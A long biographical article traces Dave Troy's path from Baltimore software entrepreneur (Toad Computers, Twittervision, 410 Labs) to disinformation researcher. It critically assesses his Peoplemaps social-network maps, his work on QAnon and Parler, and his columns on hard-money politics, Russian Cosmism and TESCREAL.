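# Dave Troy: from Baltimore technology entrepreneur to disinformation researcher

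## Software companies and community organizing in Baltimore, 1986 to 2013

Dave Troy is a Baltimore software entrepreneur who became a writer on disinformation, extremism and the politics of the technology industry. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads with intent to deceive, whereas misinformation is spread without that intent. He came to the subject through software that collected people's online posts and put them on a map. This led him to map the groups of people behind the posts, and then to ask how deceivers influence such groups.

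Most accounts of Troy's business career come from Troy himself, through conference biographies and interviews. The Atari shop he ran as a young man and the Twitter map he built in 2007 are better documented because customers and other developers also wrote about them.

### Toad Computers, ToadNet and internet telephony

Troy moved from Southern California to Maryland as a small child. At 12 he started the Toad BBS, a bulletin board system that people could dial into by phone from their own computers to leave messages and swap files. Two years later, in 1986, when he was a high school sophomore, he and a partner, Ray Mitchell, founded a mail-order firm for Atari computers. According to *David Troy, Toad Computers* (2016), an episode of the Atari podcast ANTIC, the firm soon moved into a storefront in Severna Park, south of Baltimore, grew into a business worth more than a million dollars,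 and closed in 1997. Troy later reused the Toad name for Toad Social, a social media server.

One customer's memory suggests that the small shop had a national following. Josh Renaud, who grew up in St. Louis, recalled in Break Into Chat's *The Christmas we got an Atari Jaguar* (2012) that he received the catalogs by mail and thought Toad was the biggest Atari store in the country. In December 1993 his father drove him there for the "Toad Holiday Fest", where he saw the Jaguar, a games console that Atari was then selling only in New York and San Francisco. Troy read the post and added that he and his staff had camped outside a New York store to get the display unit. But the shop depended entirely on Atari, which soon dropped home computers to concentrate on the Jaguar, and the console failed.

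By then Troy had a second business, ToadNet, a regional internet service provider he founded in 1995 that also hosted customers' websites. He also invested in Core Communications, which competed with the established telephone company for local lines. He sold ToadNet in 2004 for a reported $2.6 million. Metalocus' *Dave Troy* gives the buyer as Landmark Communications, a privately owned media group, while other accounts name Continental Broadband. Both are right, because Expedient (2004), a sister company, described the Continental group as wholly owned by Landmark. The new owner renamed the business DataPoint and moved it into Baltimore.

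For the next four years Troy worked on voice over IP, which carries telephone calls as data over the internet. eComm's *David Troy*, a speaker biography from a telecommunications conference, lists clients in the United States, South America and Europe. He contributed to Asterisk, free software that turns an ordinary computer into a telephone exchange, and built a call-center system that spread its work across many sites. His consultancy in this field was called Popvox. His telephony work ended in 2008, when, according to eComm, he decided to return to his roots in Baltimore and help entrepreneurs there get better connected. That year he and Stephen Muirhead founded Roundhouse Technologies, where he worked on data visualization, though he had already made his best-known visualization as a side project.

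### Twittervision

Twitter was less than a year old at the start of 2007. Its users published updates of up to 140 characters from a phone or computer, and newcomers found it hard to see the point. Troy's website Twittervision showed them by putting other people's updates on a world map as they came in.

To do this he needed Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs request data or actions from Twitter. Twitter (2006) announced the API on September 20, 2006, and offered the data in formats that other programs could easily read. Every request required a user's login except those for the public timeline, a running list of the latest public updates from all users. Any outside program could therefore request that list repeatedly and get new updates each time.

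As Scott Beale noted in *Twittervision*, the site used location data from Twittermap, an earlier project by another developer. People told Twittermap where they were by typing a short code into an update. *Twitter* (2007), a post on Jason Kottke's weblog, gives the example "L:10003", a New York postal code. Twittervision used this data to show updates at their authors' locations. Every few seconds a message popped up somewhere on a Google map and then vanished, according to *From Many Tweets, One Loud Voice on the Internet* (2007), the Kurzweil Library's digest of a New York Times article.

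Twittervision could show every tweet only while Twitter was small. Troy told Adrian Bye in a 2013 interview that the early volume was low enough for a viewer to watch all the world's tweets in real time. At one message every three seconds, a map can show 28,800 a day. Later in 2007, an outside directory estimated that Twitter had nearly 500,000 public users, according to MIT Technology Review's *What Is He Doing?* If each had posted just once a day, the map would have had to show almost six messages a second, far too many to read. Troy's description therefore fits the first months best, and after that Twittervision could have shown only a sample.

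Programs like his were already a burden on Twitter. In March 2007 Twitter (2007) blamed heavy API traffic for slowing its website and began to separate that traffic from ordinary visits. Co-founder Biz Stone said in September that the API carried easily ten times the traffic of the site, in remarks that Richard MacManus quotes in *Curious About Early Twitter?*

Twittervision also had a privacy failure. Some people gave the site their Twitter usernames and passwords to get extra features, and Troy's program did not check whether they had marked their updates as protected (visible only to friends). When the Guardian's technology blog blamed a fault in Twitter, Twitter (2007) replied that the API respected the setting and that Twittervision had failed to check it. Troy promised to add the check the same day.

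Was he the first developer to use the API? Personal Democracy's *Dave Troy*, a speaker profile, credits Twitter's founding team with acknowledging him as such. Troy's own words to Bye were more modest: "one of the first people". Twitter's blog from the time bears out the modest version. In the eight days after the release, Twitter featured three outside projects that used the API:

- Celly, a cartoon figure that displayed users' latest updates
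- a link that copied status messages from Apple's iChat program to Twitter
- a service that sent out famous quotations three times a day

Several developers come before Troy in the dated record. Twittermap was running before the API existed. Craig Hockenberry released Twitterrific, a program for reading and posting updates, in December 2006, and by February Twitter (2007) was passing on praise from the program's fans. Twittervision was online by March 20, 2007, when Leisa Reichelt recommended it in *Twitting yet?* (2007), a message to a mailing list. Troy may have experimented in private before that, and someone at Twitter may well have paid him the compliment.

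News reports used the map to explain what Twitter was, Troy told Bye, and within a year it was on show at the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York. Paola Antonelli curated the exhibition, "Design and the Elastic Mind", which ran from February 24 to May 12, 2008, and also included Flickrvision, Troy's companion site for the photo service Flickr. Twitter (2008) congratulated Troy and described the exhibition as more than 200 objects and concepts that joined scientific research to human habits and limits. MoMA's *Design and the Elastic Mind* (2008) presents the theme as the mental stretch of modern life, in which people cope daily with "dozens of changes in scale". The map suits that theme because it shows individual strangers' posts for a few seconds each against a view of the whole world.

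Twittervision acquired an API, which Steven Lehrburger, a student at New York University, used for a project he describes in *TwiTerra*. He traced how one message spread as others rebroadcast it, and drew the branching path on a globe. His project is closer than Twittervision to the questions Troy later took up, because it shows who passes what to whom as well as where people are.

Troy initially drew a commercial lesson. He got to know the Twitter team and, he told Bye, became eager to build something that could reach millions of people almost overnight.

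### 410 Labs

Troy tried to do that repeatedly with his next company, 410 Labs. He founded it in 2010 with Matt Koll, who had sold a search software firm, Personal Library Software, to AOL. Some profiles from those years mention a company called Distilabs instead. eComm lists Distilabs with the same two founders, the same founding year and two of the same products, so it was almost certainly an earlier name for 410 Labs.

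The partners set out to develop three ideas. Replyz used services such as Twitter to find answers to questions that might otherwise have gone unanswered. It therefore depended on another company's goodwill. MacManus recounts in *Twitter in 2007* how Twitter turned against many of its outside developers in 2012.

Shortmail was an experiment with the rules of email that limited the length of messages. Troy told Bye that people behave as they do in email partly because of how its designers built it. Anyone can send a message for free, and the recipient has to do the work of dealing with it. Troy had noticed that he answered short emails quickly and put off those that ran to several pages, and he expected other people to do the same.

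Mailstrom, the third product, helped people clear out their email without changing how email worked. It connected to any mailbox that used IMAP, a common standard for reading mail stored on a server, and sorted messages into bundles by sender, mailing list or subject. A user could then archive, delete or label a whole bundle at once.

Troy gave the example of an inbox of 10,000 messages. The most frequent sender might account for 500 of them and the next for 450, and by dealing with such bundles the user could get down to about 150 messages "in just a few clicks". The principle is sound, because a few newsletters, shops and social networks send a large share of most people's mail, and most of what remains needs a human answer. But it would take more than a few clicks to remove 9,850 messages, because if the largest bundle holds 500 and no other holds more than 450, the user has to clear at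 least 22 bundles. The number would be higher in practice, since the bundles keep shrinking. That is still far less work than 9,850 separate decisions, and selecting several bundles together would reduce it further.

Troy and Koll shelved the idea for Mailstrom for a time because of technical problems, then sent a rough version to friends, family and other founders whom their investors knew. These first users hated it, and their survey answers called it ugly, a horrible idea and the worst product they had ever seen. The company went through about seventeen rounds of surveys. It also found strangers through Facebook and around town, offered them free pizza, and had its engineers watch them struggle with the software. Troy thought this was more useful than online feedback because people who dislike a website leave without commenting, while those who love it write in, so a company that relies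 only on those messages hears from people who already share its opinion.

In February 2013 the advice site Lifehacker published an article about Mailstrom. Technical.ly's *Mailstrom* reported that the service then grew from 6,000 users to about 30,000 in roughly three weeks, with another 6,000 people on a waiting list. Troy told Bye that the service had grown 525 percent in five weeks, which is consistent with that report. Both figures come from the company and count sign-ups, most of them from one burst of publicity, so they are weak evidence of how many people stayed or would pay. Troy planned to find out by adding a subscription for heavier use alongside a limited free version. Gust's *410 Labs, Inc*, an undated profile on a site for startups seeking investors, lists five employees. It also names backers such as 500 Startups and the Maryland Venture Fund, but marks them as unconfirmed.

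410 Labs outlived its first products. In May 2026 the App Store still listed it as the seller of Chuck, an email app for Apple devices that groups messages by sender, subject or time and lets the user delete them in batches. Chuck is recognizably based on the same idea as Mailstrom, but adds software on the phone that suggests what to delete. It is less clear whether Mailstrom still had many users by then, and what part Troy played in the company.

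### Organizing in Baltimore

Troy had begun organizing other entrepreneurs before he started 410 Labs. He co-founded Beehive Baltimore, a shared workplace for technologists, artists and people starting companies. It was inside the Emerging Technology Center, a business incubator on the city's waterfront. Metalocus calls Beehive the first coworking space in Baltimore. Troy told Bye that the city had several by 2013. Coworking was spreading in many American cities in those years, so Baltimore might have gained them without Beehive.

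Troy also co-founded Baltimore Angels, a group of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. Its members were entrepreneurs, some of whom had sold their businesses. They met every two months to look for firms that had just outgrown funding from friends and family. Bmore Media's *Turk of Tech* (2010), which followed Troy through a working day, names two companies, AwayFind and Oculis, that he had invested in and connected through the group.

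Troy favored making many small investments. Discussing InvestMaryland, a state plan to raise money for young companies, he imagined dividing $10 million into investments of $50,000. That would start 200 companies, and he said he would be delighted if five percent of them, or ten, became great successes. His calculation leaves out the larger investments those ten would need later, which would be hard to raise in a city with few venture capital firms.

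In 2009 Troy founded TEDxMidAtlantic, a conference of short talks licensed by the TED organization. It lasted longer than most of his local projects. A later Technical.ly biography, from when he was calling himself a "disinformation specialist", still lists him as its co-curator.

The most public of these efforts was BmoreFiber, Baltimore's bid for a very fast fiber-optic network that Google proposed to build. Google invited American communities to compete for the network in 2010, and Troy helped organize the bid with the mayor's office, the Greater Baltimore Committee and the Economic Alliance of Greater Baltimore, the last two of which were business groups. He wrote at the time that the bid had started a city-wide conversation about infrastructure and would be worthwhile whatever Google decided. Google chose Kansas City, Kansas, in 2011. The bid brought Troy, a programmer who held no public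 office, into contact with politicians, and he was due to attend a press conference on a state broadband plan with Maryland's governor and both its senators.

He told Bye that he had turned down a chance in his early twenties to move to San Francisco for the first internet boom, and that he had come to think his mission, if he had one, was "to bring the Silicon Valley mindset to places like Baltimore". He meant to set an example by starting things in a city where that was harder. In 2013 he described Baltimore as lacking that mindset and said the city would benefit from it. He was also using Facebook and Twitter for what he called civic journalism, getting people to organize around local questions that received little attention. His next project, Peoplemaps, used data from such networks to map the city's social groups.

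## From mapping cities to studying disinformation, 2007 to 2021

Peoplemaps placed people according to their ties with one another rather than by geography, unlike Twittervision, which had shown where people were when they posted. Troy and others built the first version of Peoplemaps at Baltimore's Civic Hack Day in February 2011. By September 2013, Troy was trying to map every Twitter user in the city along with their followers, as Technical.ly (2013) reported.

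### How Peoplemaps worked

Troy first collected accounts by inviting Baltimore residents to let his application read their Twitter connections. It recorded who followed whom but not what they wrote. By late 2014 he was grouping people by whom they talked to as well as whom they followed, according to TED's *Fascinating maps of how people connect in Istanbul, Baltimore, Barcelona and more* (2014). The project also used data from Facebook, LinkedIn and AngelList, a site for startups and their investors.

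A program then drew each account as a dot, each relationship as a line and each community of interest in its own color. The project's own description, which Metalocus reprinted, compares the relationships to springs that pull people together. Programs of this kind usually also make all the dots repel one another, so that the springs don't pull everything into a heap. The dots move until the forces balance. People with many ties in common end up in a clump, and an account with followers on both sides of the map ends up somewhere between them. Only relative distance has meaning. The map of San Francisco resembled the city's peninsula, but its caption warned readers that this was a coincidence.

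Troy then worked with people who knew each city to find out what each cluster talked about most. He judged race largely from profile pictures. The software could find a cluster, but people had to choose a name for it, such as "geeks" or "hipsters", and some members of any cluster would not fit its name.

One way to measure the separation between groups is to calculate the share of ties that cross between them. In two groups of five people where everyone knows everyone else in their own group, each group has 10 ties. If one friendship joins the two groups, one tie in 21 crosses between them, or just under 5 percent.

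Network researchers often also calculate modularity, which subtracts the share of ties expected inside the groups by chance from the actual share. Each group here contains 10 of the 21 ties and half of all the tie ends. If someone cut every tie in two and rejoined the ends at random, about a quarter of the ties would fall inside each group. The score is therefore 2 × (10/21 − 1/4), or about 0.45. The maximum for two groups is 0.5, when no ties cross between them. If five friendships crossed instead of one, the score would drop to 0.30.

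Troy compared the shapes of the maps and gave no such scores in his talk or in his essay on St. Louis. He used "eccentricity" for the stretched look of a divided city. (In network mathematics, the term means the number of steps from one person to the most distant other person.) Shape is a rougher guide than a score because it also depends on the settings of the drawing program.

### What the Baltimore map showed

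In *Social maps that reveal a city's intersections — and separations* (2014), a talk at the TEDGlobal conference, Troy placed himself at the far right of the Baltimore map, among the geeks and the local TEDx community. The users at the other end were mostly African American and Latino. Many of them followed hip-hop, and they identified more with the wider Washington region than with Baltimore. Sports were in the middle, with the Orioles, the Ravens, the swimmer Michael Phelps and the sportswear company Under Armour. Troy called sports the only bridge between the two ends. People at his own end nicknamed the city "Smalltimore" because they kept running into each other, and he attributed this to their failure to explore the rest of the city.

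Other cities looked different. Technology workers filled the top half of the San Francisco map, where Twitter employees formed their own cluster. Rio de Janeiro was much more mixed, and Barcelona reminded Troy of a beach ball. He concluded that people choose segregation and could choose to stop it. He also thought that anyone able to reshape a city's relationships might have some responsibility to do so.

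Later research supports part of this. In *Who Follows Whom?*, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues (2026) matched 1.1 million Twitter accounts to American voter records to study who followed whom. Race and age both mattered, but distance mattered most. Because American neighborhoods are segregated, people who followed others nearby tended to follow people of their own race. Some of the sorting Troy saw therefore probably reflected residential segregation, which many residents had little choice about and which is far harder to change than whom they follow. The researchers also found that Twitter users sorted themselves less by similarity than people usually do offline, so a Twitter map may understate how separately people live.

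Following someone is also a weak relationship. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues treat it as attention, which the other person need not return. Two residents who both follow the Ravens share an interest but may never have been in contact. The position of sports on the map is evidence of that shared interest, but Troy would have needed other data to learn whether fans from the two ends ever talked to each other.

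Twitter users are also not the whole population of a city. Troy told Shen (2014), in *Map of online Baltimore shows a segregated city*, that the map roughly matched Baltimore's racial makeup, but also that minorities used Twitter more than white people did. These claims are hard to reconcile, because heavier use by one group ought to make it too large on the map. Even a perfect racial match would leave out everyone who didn't use Twitter. Comparisons between cities are even less reliable. Troy estimated that Munich used Twitter at most a tenth as much as Barcelona, so its map covered a much narrower slice of residents. The broad finding that Baltimore is segregated is reliable, because the census records the same segregation street by street. The map added detail about what people on each side cared about.

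Troy also wanted to use the maps for prediction. In August 2014 a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis with about 21,000 people. Ferguson was too small to map alone, so Troy mapped the whole area inside the St. Louis ring road. In *Divided city*, Troy (2014) found the map strikingly similar in shape to Baltimore's and asked whether such data could identify places where racial tension "might erupt into social unrest". Four months later, riots broke out in Baltimore after Freddie Gray died of injuries he suffered in police custody.

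This is weak evidence of a successful forecast, because Troy had compared St. Louis with his home town, where Technical.ly had already reported plenty of protests over police killings elsewhere. A proper test would rank many cities in advance and then count the unrest in well-mixed cities as well as divided ones. It would also have to account for policing, which set off the unrest in both places and does not appear on a map of Twitter ties.

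### The turn to politics

Some of the city maps already had a political side. On his map of Istanbul, Troy noticed a cluster of accounts that seemed to exist mainly to repeat other people's posts, and he suspected astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. In 2015 he mapped the followers of the Baltimore police account. Technical.ly reported that he found a cluster of other police departments right beside one of "right-wing activists". Baltimore's police also had many young black followers, a group he could not detect in St. Louis.

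This was a significant change of method. For a city map, the researcher starts with everyone he can find in a place, whether or not they have anything in common. The followers of one account have all chosen to follow it, so a map of them is bound to contain a connected group. Troy's later work on political networks mostly started from people he already had reason to suspect.

He described that later work to Heidi Siegmund Cuda in *The Network*, an interview that Byline Times published in March 2021. In 2016, he said, he began looking into Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters and was backed by the American investor Robert Mercer. He was also following the Kremlin's campaign in Ukraine. The Cambridge Analytica inquiry marked a change of subject for him, though he reported no findings from it in the interview.

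Troy's move from mapping cities to studying disinformation took several years. In January 2020, while still running 410 Labs, he told Irish Tech News that he wanted to shift the discussion of disinformation toward "healthy information environments". He was organizing two conferences on the subject that year.

Troy told Cuda that he spent most of his time in 2020 on COVID-19 disinformation, Parler and QAnon. Parler was a social network popular with the American right. QAnon was a conspiracy movement that began in 2017 around anonymous posts about a supposed secret cabal opposed by Donald Trump. Troy thought Parler and QAnon each looked like "an op of some kind", meaning an influence operation, and he saw some of the same people behind all three.

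Weinberg and Dawson (2021), in *From Anti-Vaxxer Moms to Militia Men*, also found this overlap in Facebook groups that formed against lockdowns in spring 2020, which drew on opponents of vaccination, anti-government militias and QAnon supporters. But lockdowns gave all of these people a grievance at the same time, so they could have met without anyone arranging it.

### Disinformation and social capital

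Troy began a working draft titled *Disinformation and its effects on social capital networks* in 2021 and was still revising it years later. Social capital means the relationships and trust a person can draw on. Troy (2021) argues that disinformation does its damage by rearranging those relationships, and that people who treat it as a problem of technology or fact-checking have misunderstood it.

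Troy starts from the idea that people tend to believe what those around them believe. Sharing those beliefs becomes part of belonging to the group, so a person who gives one up risks losing friends and a sense of identity. Disinformation exploits this by breaking people's ties with family and old friends and giving them new ties to others who share the false belief and confirm it. By then, a correction does little good, and Troy compares it to pouring water on a forest that has already burned down.

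He calls the end state a cult, which in his sense needs no leader. He considers a network harmful when its members have many ties to each other and too few to outsiders, and also tend to break society's norms in ways that cause harm. The worked example above shows why he needs both conditions. Each group of five has every possible tie among its members and one link to the outside, which shows that the group is isolated, but a researcher would have to look at what its members do before calling it harmful.

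The draft also defines disinformation more broadly than most writers do, as information that someone spreads with intent to harm. Troy adds that information can be true and still damage a network. He is right that true stories can be used to do harm, but accurate reporting of corruption also breaks up friendships and sets factions against each other. If damage to relationships is the measure, someone has to decide which relationships deserve protection. Troy admits that this raises hard ethical questions and doubts that any single body has the moral authority to settle them. He argues for acting anyway, because otherwise propagandists will be the ones who reshape people's relationships.

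Troy's argument is weakest on cause and effect. Lonely people may be drawn to conspiracy communities, and conspiracy beliefs may also make people lonely. Troy accepts both, but the policy he recommends depends on how much each contributes. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people's relationships before and after they encountered the false material. At this point in the draft, Troy left himself a note to add more citations on broken ties.

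His remedies are less contentious than the theory. He wants new ties between city and countryside, between races, and between rich and poor. He also suggests greatly expanding national service, military or civilian, for people aged 18 to 22, which might be worthwhile even if disinformation has broken up few friendships.

Troy put the theory more sharply in the Cuda interview, describing QAnon as "the weaponisation of social capital to create cult-like behaviours" and its followers as victims of something intended to harm them. Many followers did suffer, losing relatives and sometimes their liberty, but their suffering doesn't show that anyone intended it. The word "victims" also leaves out how much the followers contributed. Starbird, Arif and Wilson argue in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* that influence operations function through the joint work of online crowds. QAnon followers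 spent hours interpreting clues, making videos and recruiting friends, so someone who had been deceived could also deceive others.

### Connection and coordination

In a February 2021 Twitter thread, *QAnon was enabled in part by former military and intelligence professionals*, Troy (2021) argued that these professionals had lent the movement credibility and passed its messages on to the public. He placed Michael Flynn, a retired general and Trump's first national security adviser, "at the very center of the Q operation". Flynn did not respond to Cuda's request for comment.

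Troy's evidence consisted largely of who the promoters were, what they had done before and whom they knew. Such evidence is easy to overrate. If 1,000 people are active in a movement and each has 100 contacts within it, two picked at random will have about 10 contacts in common (100 × 100 ÷ 1,000), even if they have never heard of each other. Searching for links makes the problem worse. Troy notes in his draft that 50 people can form 1,225 relationships. If each pair has a one-in-a-hundred chance of some striking coincidence, such as service in the same unit, a diligent researcher will find about 12.

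Shared interests also create links. Troy told Cuda that people connected with the Council for National Policy, an alliance of American conservatives formed in 1981, had coordinated campaigns with Kremlin-linked groups in Russia. He pointed to the World Congress of Families, whose meetings brought American campaigners to Russia from 2011. He said the campaigners went because they saw Vladimir Putin's circle as capitalist, Orthodox and pro-family. But people with that much in common would meet and echo each other whether or not anyone was directing them. Neither organization replied to Byline Times.

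Better evidence of direction would be instructions, payments, contracts, or proof that one person controlled many accounts. It can also help to find many accounts posting the same wording before it has appeared anywhere else in public. A comparison group can help too, because if retired officers who promoted QAnon had no more contacts with each other than retired officers who ignored it, those contacts would explain very little.

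Troy told Cuda that he had at first concluded that people with experience in psychological operations were controlling QAnon. By March 2021 he thought it was "something more organic than that", which had emerged from anonymous message boards and begun to spread. In conceding this, he separated the people who started the movement from those who later made use of it.

The early history of QAnon fits the revised view better. Mapping Militants, a research project on extremist groups, describes how a right-wing YouTube vlogger presented the first posts to her audience in November 2017 as a puzzle to solve. Suspected Russian accounts began spreading her video only after that. By mid-December, videos explaining QAnon had almost 200,000 views. An audience of that size gives promoters a reason to carry on without orders. Krebs on Security (2021) noted widespread speculation that administrators of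 the message board hosting the posts also wrote them, which is quite different from the theory of a military operation.

### The January 6 project

After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Troy joined a research team with much better data. *Parler and the Road to the Capitol Attack* (Rondeaux, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) lists him as one of the team's principal investigators, but not as one of the study's six authors. Future Frontlines, a program of the think tank New America, worked on the project with Arizona State University, whose Information Competition Lab confirms the partnership in *Future Frontlines*. Troy's own profile adds that he was a fellow at New America and a research associate at the university, but unlike his role in the project, those titles lack independent confirmation.

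The consortium's records contain evidence of more than ties. The Intercept's *The Digital General* used them to trace Flynn's dealings with QAnon's audience. In November 2016, almost a year before the first QAnon post, Flynn credited Trump's victory to an "army of digital soldiers", a phrase QAnon followers later took up. In 2019 he applied to register "Digital Soldiers" as a trademark, and that October a Florida company of nearly the same name listed him, his brother and his son as managers. These documents are good evidence that Flynn sought to profit from the movement, but they do not establish that he started it or wrote its messages. Flynn did not respond to The Intercept either, and members of his family have gone to court over press claims linking them to QAnon.

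The team also had an unusually full record of Parler, because the company had left its data open to anyone who knew where to look. The study covered an estimated 183 million posts, according to Mother Jones' *A New Report Connects the Dots on Parler’s Role Ahead of January 6* (2022). Rondeaux and colleagues found that Parler seemed to have built its business on Trump supporters whom other networks had banned or alienated. The influential users they examined were proud of being banned from Twitter. Links mostly came into Parler from outside and seldom went the other way. The researchers argued that Facebook and Twitter had been instrumental in popularizing the campaign to overturn the election.

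Commercial motives and angry users thus explain much of what had made Parler look like an operation to Troy. *The International Embrace of Parler by Right-Wing and Populist Parties*, from the Illiberalism Studies Program, likewise links the post-election rush to Parler with the warning labels larger networks were putting on claims of voter fraud.

The Russian connections people found at the time add little. Market Realist's *Parler Allegedly Linked to Russian IRA Trolls* describes a thread in which Troy recounted how Parler's founder had met his Russian wife, but their marriage is not evidence of who directed the company. Parler also had dealings with DDoS-Guard, a Russian firm whose clients included the Ministry of Defense (Fortune, 2021), but that was in January 2021, after Amazon had cut Parler off and more than two years after the network launched in August 2018.

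Activity on Parler rose sharply around public events, including the George Floyd protests in May 2020 and the pro-Trump rallies that November. Either ordinary users reacting to the news or organizers timing their posts to it would produce such peaks. Rondeaux and colleagues found that the early version of Parler was especially vulnerable to automated accounts and astroturfing. Some accounts that spread Flynn's posts behaved like bots, although the Arizona State researchers cautioned that several people sharing one account can look much the same. Influence operations may well have taken place on Parler even if the platform itself was not one.

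## Writing for the Washington Spectator, 2022 to 2026

After the Parler study, which covered one website over about two years, Troy looked for the origins of January 6 in a century of American politics. He had tried out an early version of this investigation that February in *The Libertarian Roots of January 6th with James Scaminaci* (2022), an episode of his podcast Dave Troy Presents with a researcher who studies the Christian right.

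The full version came out in June 2022 in The Washington Spectator, a small progressive journal that depends on reader donations. The Spectator credits its founding in 1971 to Tristram Coffin, a Capitol Hill reporter and critic of the Vietnam War. AJR, a magazine about journalism, traces it to Washington Watch, an earlier newsletter that a group of antiwar businessmen had started. The Spectator has always published opinion as well as reporting, and its editor and publisher, Hamilton Fish, gave Troy space for a very long argument.

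### "Paranoia on Parade"

In *Paranoia on Parade*, Troy (2022) argued that the attack on the Capitol grew out of a long campaign by wealthy Americans against government control of money. Until 1933 the US government promised to exchange dollars for gold at $20.67 an ounce. It therefore couldn't issue many more dollars than its gold could cover, which limited what it could spend. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks that March, ordered Americans to hand in their gold a month later, and took on debt to pay for the New Deal. According to Troy, industrialists saw this as an attack on their wealth and power and founded groups such as the American Liberty League to fight it.

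The League failed, but Troy follows the grievance through later organizations. Robert LeFevre, a broadcaster who had helped lead a gold-obsessed religious movement called "I AM", opened the libertarian Freedom School in Colorado in the 1950s. The anti-communist John Birch Society followed in 1958. When Richard Nixon ended the dollar's last tie to gold in 1971, he alarmed a new generation of "goldbugs", people who think only gold is sound money. Some of them helped form the Council for National Policy a decade later. In 1997 James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg predicted in *The Sovereign Individual* that digital cash would free individuals from central banks. The book impressed Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal. Troy treats bitcoin, which has a fixed limit of 21 million coins, as the new gold.

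The article has more than 260 endnotes. It is strongest where Troy follows one person between organizations. Charles Koch, the industrialist and political donor, attended LeFevre's school in 1964 and joined its board. Stewart Rhodes advised Ron Paul's pro-gold presidential campaign in 2008 and founded the Oath Keepers militia the next year. Five months after the article appeared, a jury convicted Rhodes of seditious conspiracy over January 6.

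Many other links depend on family or geography. Troy notes that Adam Laxalt, then running for the Senate in Nevada, was the grandson of a senator who had heard about a gold hunt in the Philippines. He includes Marjorie Taylor Greene partly because her Georgia district covered much of the district a Birch Society leader had represented. He includes a newspaper article about the shares of GameStop, a video game retailer, partly because of the occupation of its writer's father. None of these links is evidence of what the younger person believed or did.

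Some of the numbers also needed checking. The Philippine gold was a treasure that Japanese forces had supposedly hidden during the Second World War. Troy writes that historians disagree about whether it existed, and that for his purposes it matters only that Birch Society members believed in it. That is reasonable, and he cites a 1987 letter proposing to spend the gold on weapons programs. But he also reports as fact that two senior American officials demanded 73,000 metric tons of it from President Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. That is about nine times the US government's reserve of roughly 8,100 tons, and more than half of all the gold mined by then.

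Troy's comparison between bitcoin and the technocracy movement of the 1930s also fails. The technocrats wanted to replace money with certificates based on the energy needed to make each product. Troy says bitcoin mirrors this "exactly", because computers must use energy to create new coins. But if bitcoin's miners double the energy they use, the software makes their task harder and releases coins at about the same rate as before. The energy protects the record of payments from tampering but doesn't set the value of anything.

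The biggest gap in Troy's argument is between gold and the riot. He concedes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign did not emphasize the gold standard or cryptocurrency. His most direct link to January 6 is that, the day before, visitors left stickers advertising a joke military contractor called GOLDCORP on two Democrats' office plaques. He also says members of the Council for National Policy played key roles in the effort to overturn the election. But a council of leading conservatives would have members in almost any large conservative campaign, whatever they thought about gold. The crowd had come to stop Congress from confirming Trump's defeat. Troy's article is useful as a history of hard-money politics, but it does not show that hard money explains the attack.

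### "The Wide Angle" and Russian Cosmism

Fish then invited Troy to write a monthly column. Troy introduced it that autumn in *The Wide Angle*, saying that many of his team's stories came from network analysis and that they let the evidence lead them to the story. His columns on ideology contain little of that analysis and mostly trace who read whom, who worked with whom and which ideas resemble each other.

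In his opening column, Troy introduced Russian Cosmism, a school of thought about settling space and overcoming death. Nikolai Fyodorov hoped that science would raise the dead, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out formulas for space rockets. Vladimir Vernadsky developed the idea of the noosphere, a layer of thought around the earth that Troy describes as a global brain. Troy argued that Vladimir Putin was promoting the noosphere as an alternative to a world of sovereign states, with rule by the wise replacing democracy.

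Troy had two main pieces of evidence. Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino, claims to have invented a "nooscope" for measuring global consciousness, and the historian Marlene Laruelle devoted the first chapter of her 2018 book on Russian nationalism to Cosmism. Together, these suggest that the ideas circulate among Russian nationalists and have reached at least one powerful official. But Troy would need evidence that Putin made a decision because of them. The war in Ukraine is poor evidence, since Putin was fighting for territory and control of a neighboring state, and rulers have fought for those things for centuries without believing in a noosphere.

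### The TESCREAL column

In 2023 Troy, in *The Wide Angle*, connected Cosmism to Silicon Valley. He used TESCREAL, an acronym that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had coined for seven movements:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- **Extropianism:** technology can extend human life, perhaps indefinitely.
- **Singularitarianism:** machines will begin to improve themselves, and progress will then accelerate beyond human control.
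- **Cosmism:** humanity should spread through space and, in the Russian version, resurrect the dead.
- **Rationalism:** people can learn to reason better, an aim that drew a community to the website LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and work.
- **Longtermism:** effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

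Troy took from Gebru and Torres the claim that these movements overlap, though he added that he had noticed it independently. Some people do belong to more than one, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has been prominent in both transhumanism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label can help outsiders see assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. The label covers both men, so readers can't use it to predict what either will want a government to do.

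Troy conceded that combining the seven ideologies might seem "dangerously reductive", but argued that information warfare was dividing the world into a Eurasian camp and an Atlantic one, and that the ideologies belonged in the Eurasian camp. This argument assumes the link to Russia, which is the claim in the column that most needs proof. He also wrote that the movements tend to occur alongside men's rights and pickup-artist communities. He could have tested this by using his Peoplemaps methods to measure how many followers the groups shared, but he gave no figures.

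Troy also followed Torres in arguing that these movements use future lives to justify harm in the present. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, an action that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million lives on average. A strict calculation would therefore put that action ahead of rescuing a million people alive today.

Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally treat such results as paradoxes to be solved, and that large effective altruist funders support charities for present people as well as future ones. People who worry about AI also tend to expect the danger within decades and don't think it is tiny. A one percent chance of killing eight billion living people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, which is serious even without counting future lives. Troy's best example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he wanted to get rich to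 fund effective altruism and then committed an enormous fraud. His case is a fair warning about people who think their goals excuse their methods, but it is weak evidence of what the whole movement teaches, because he was one man and effective altruists condemned the fraud.

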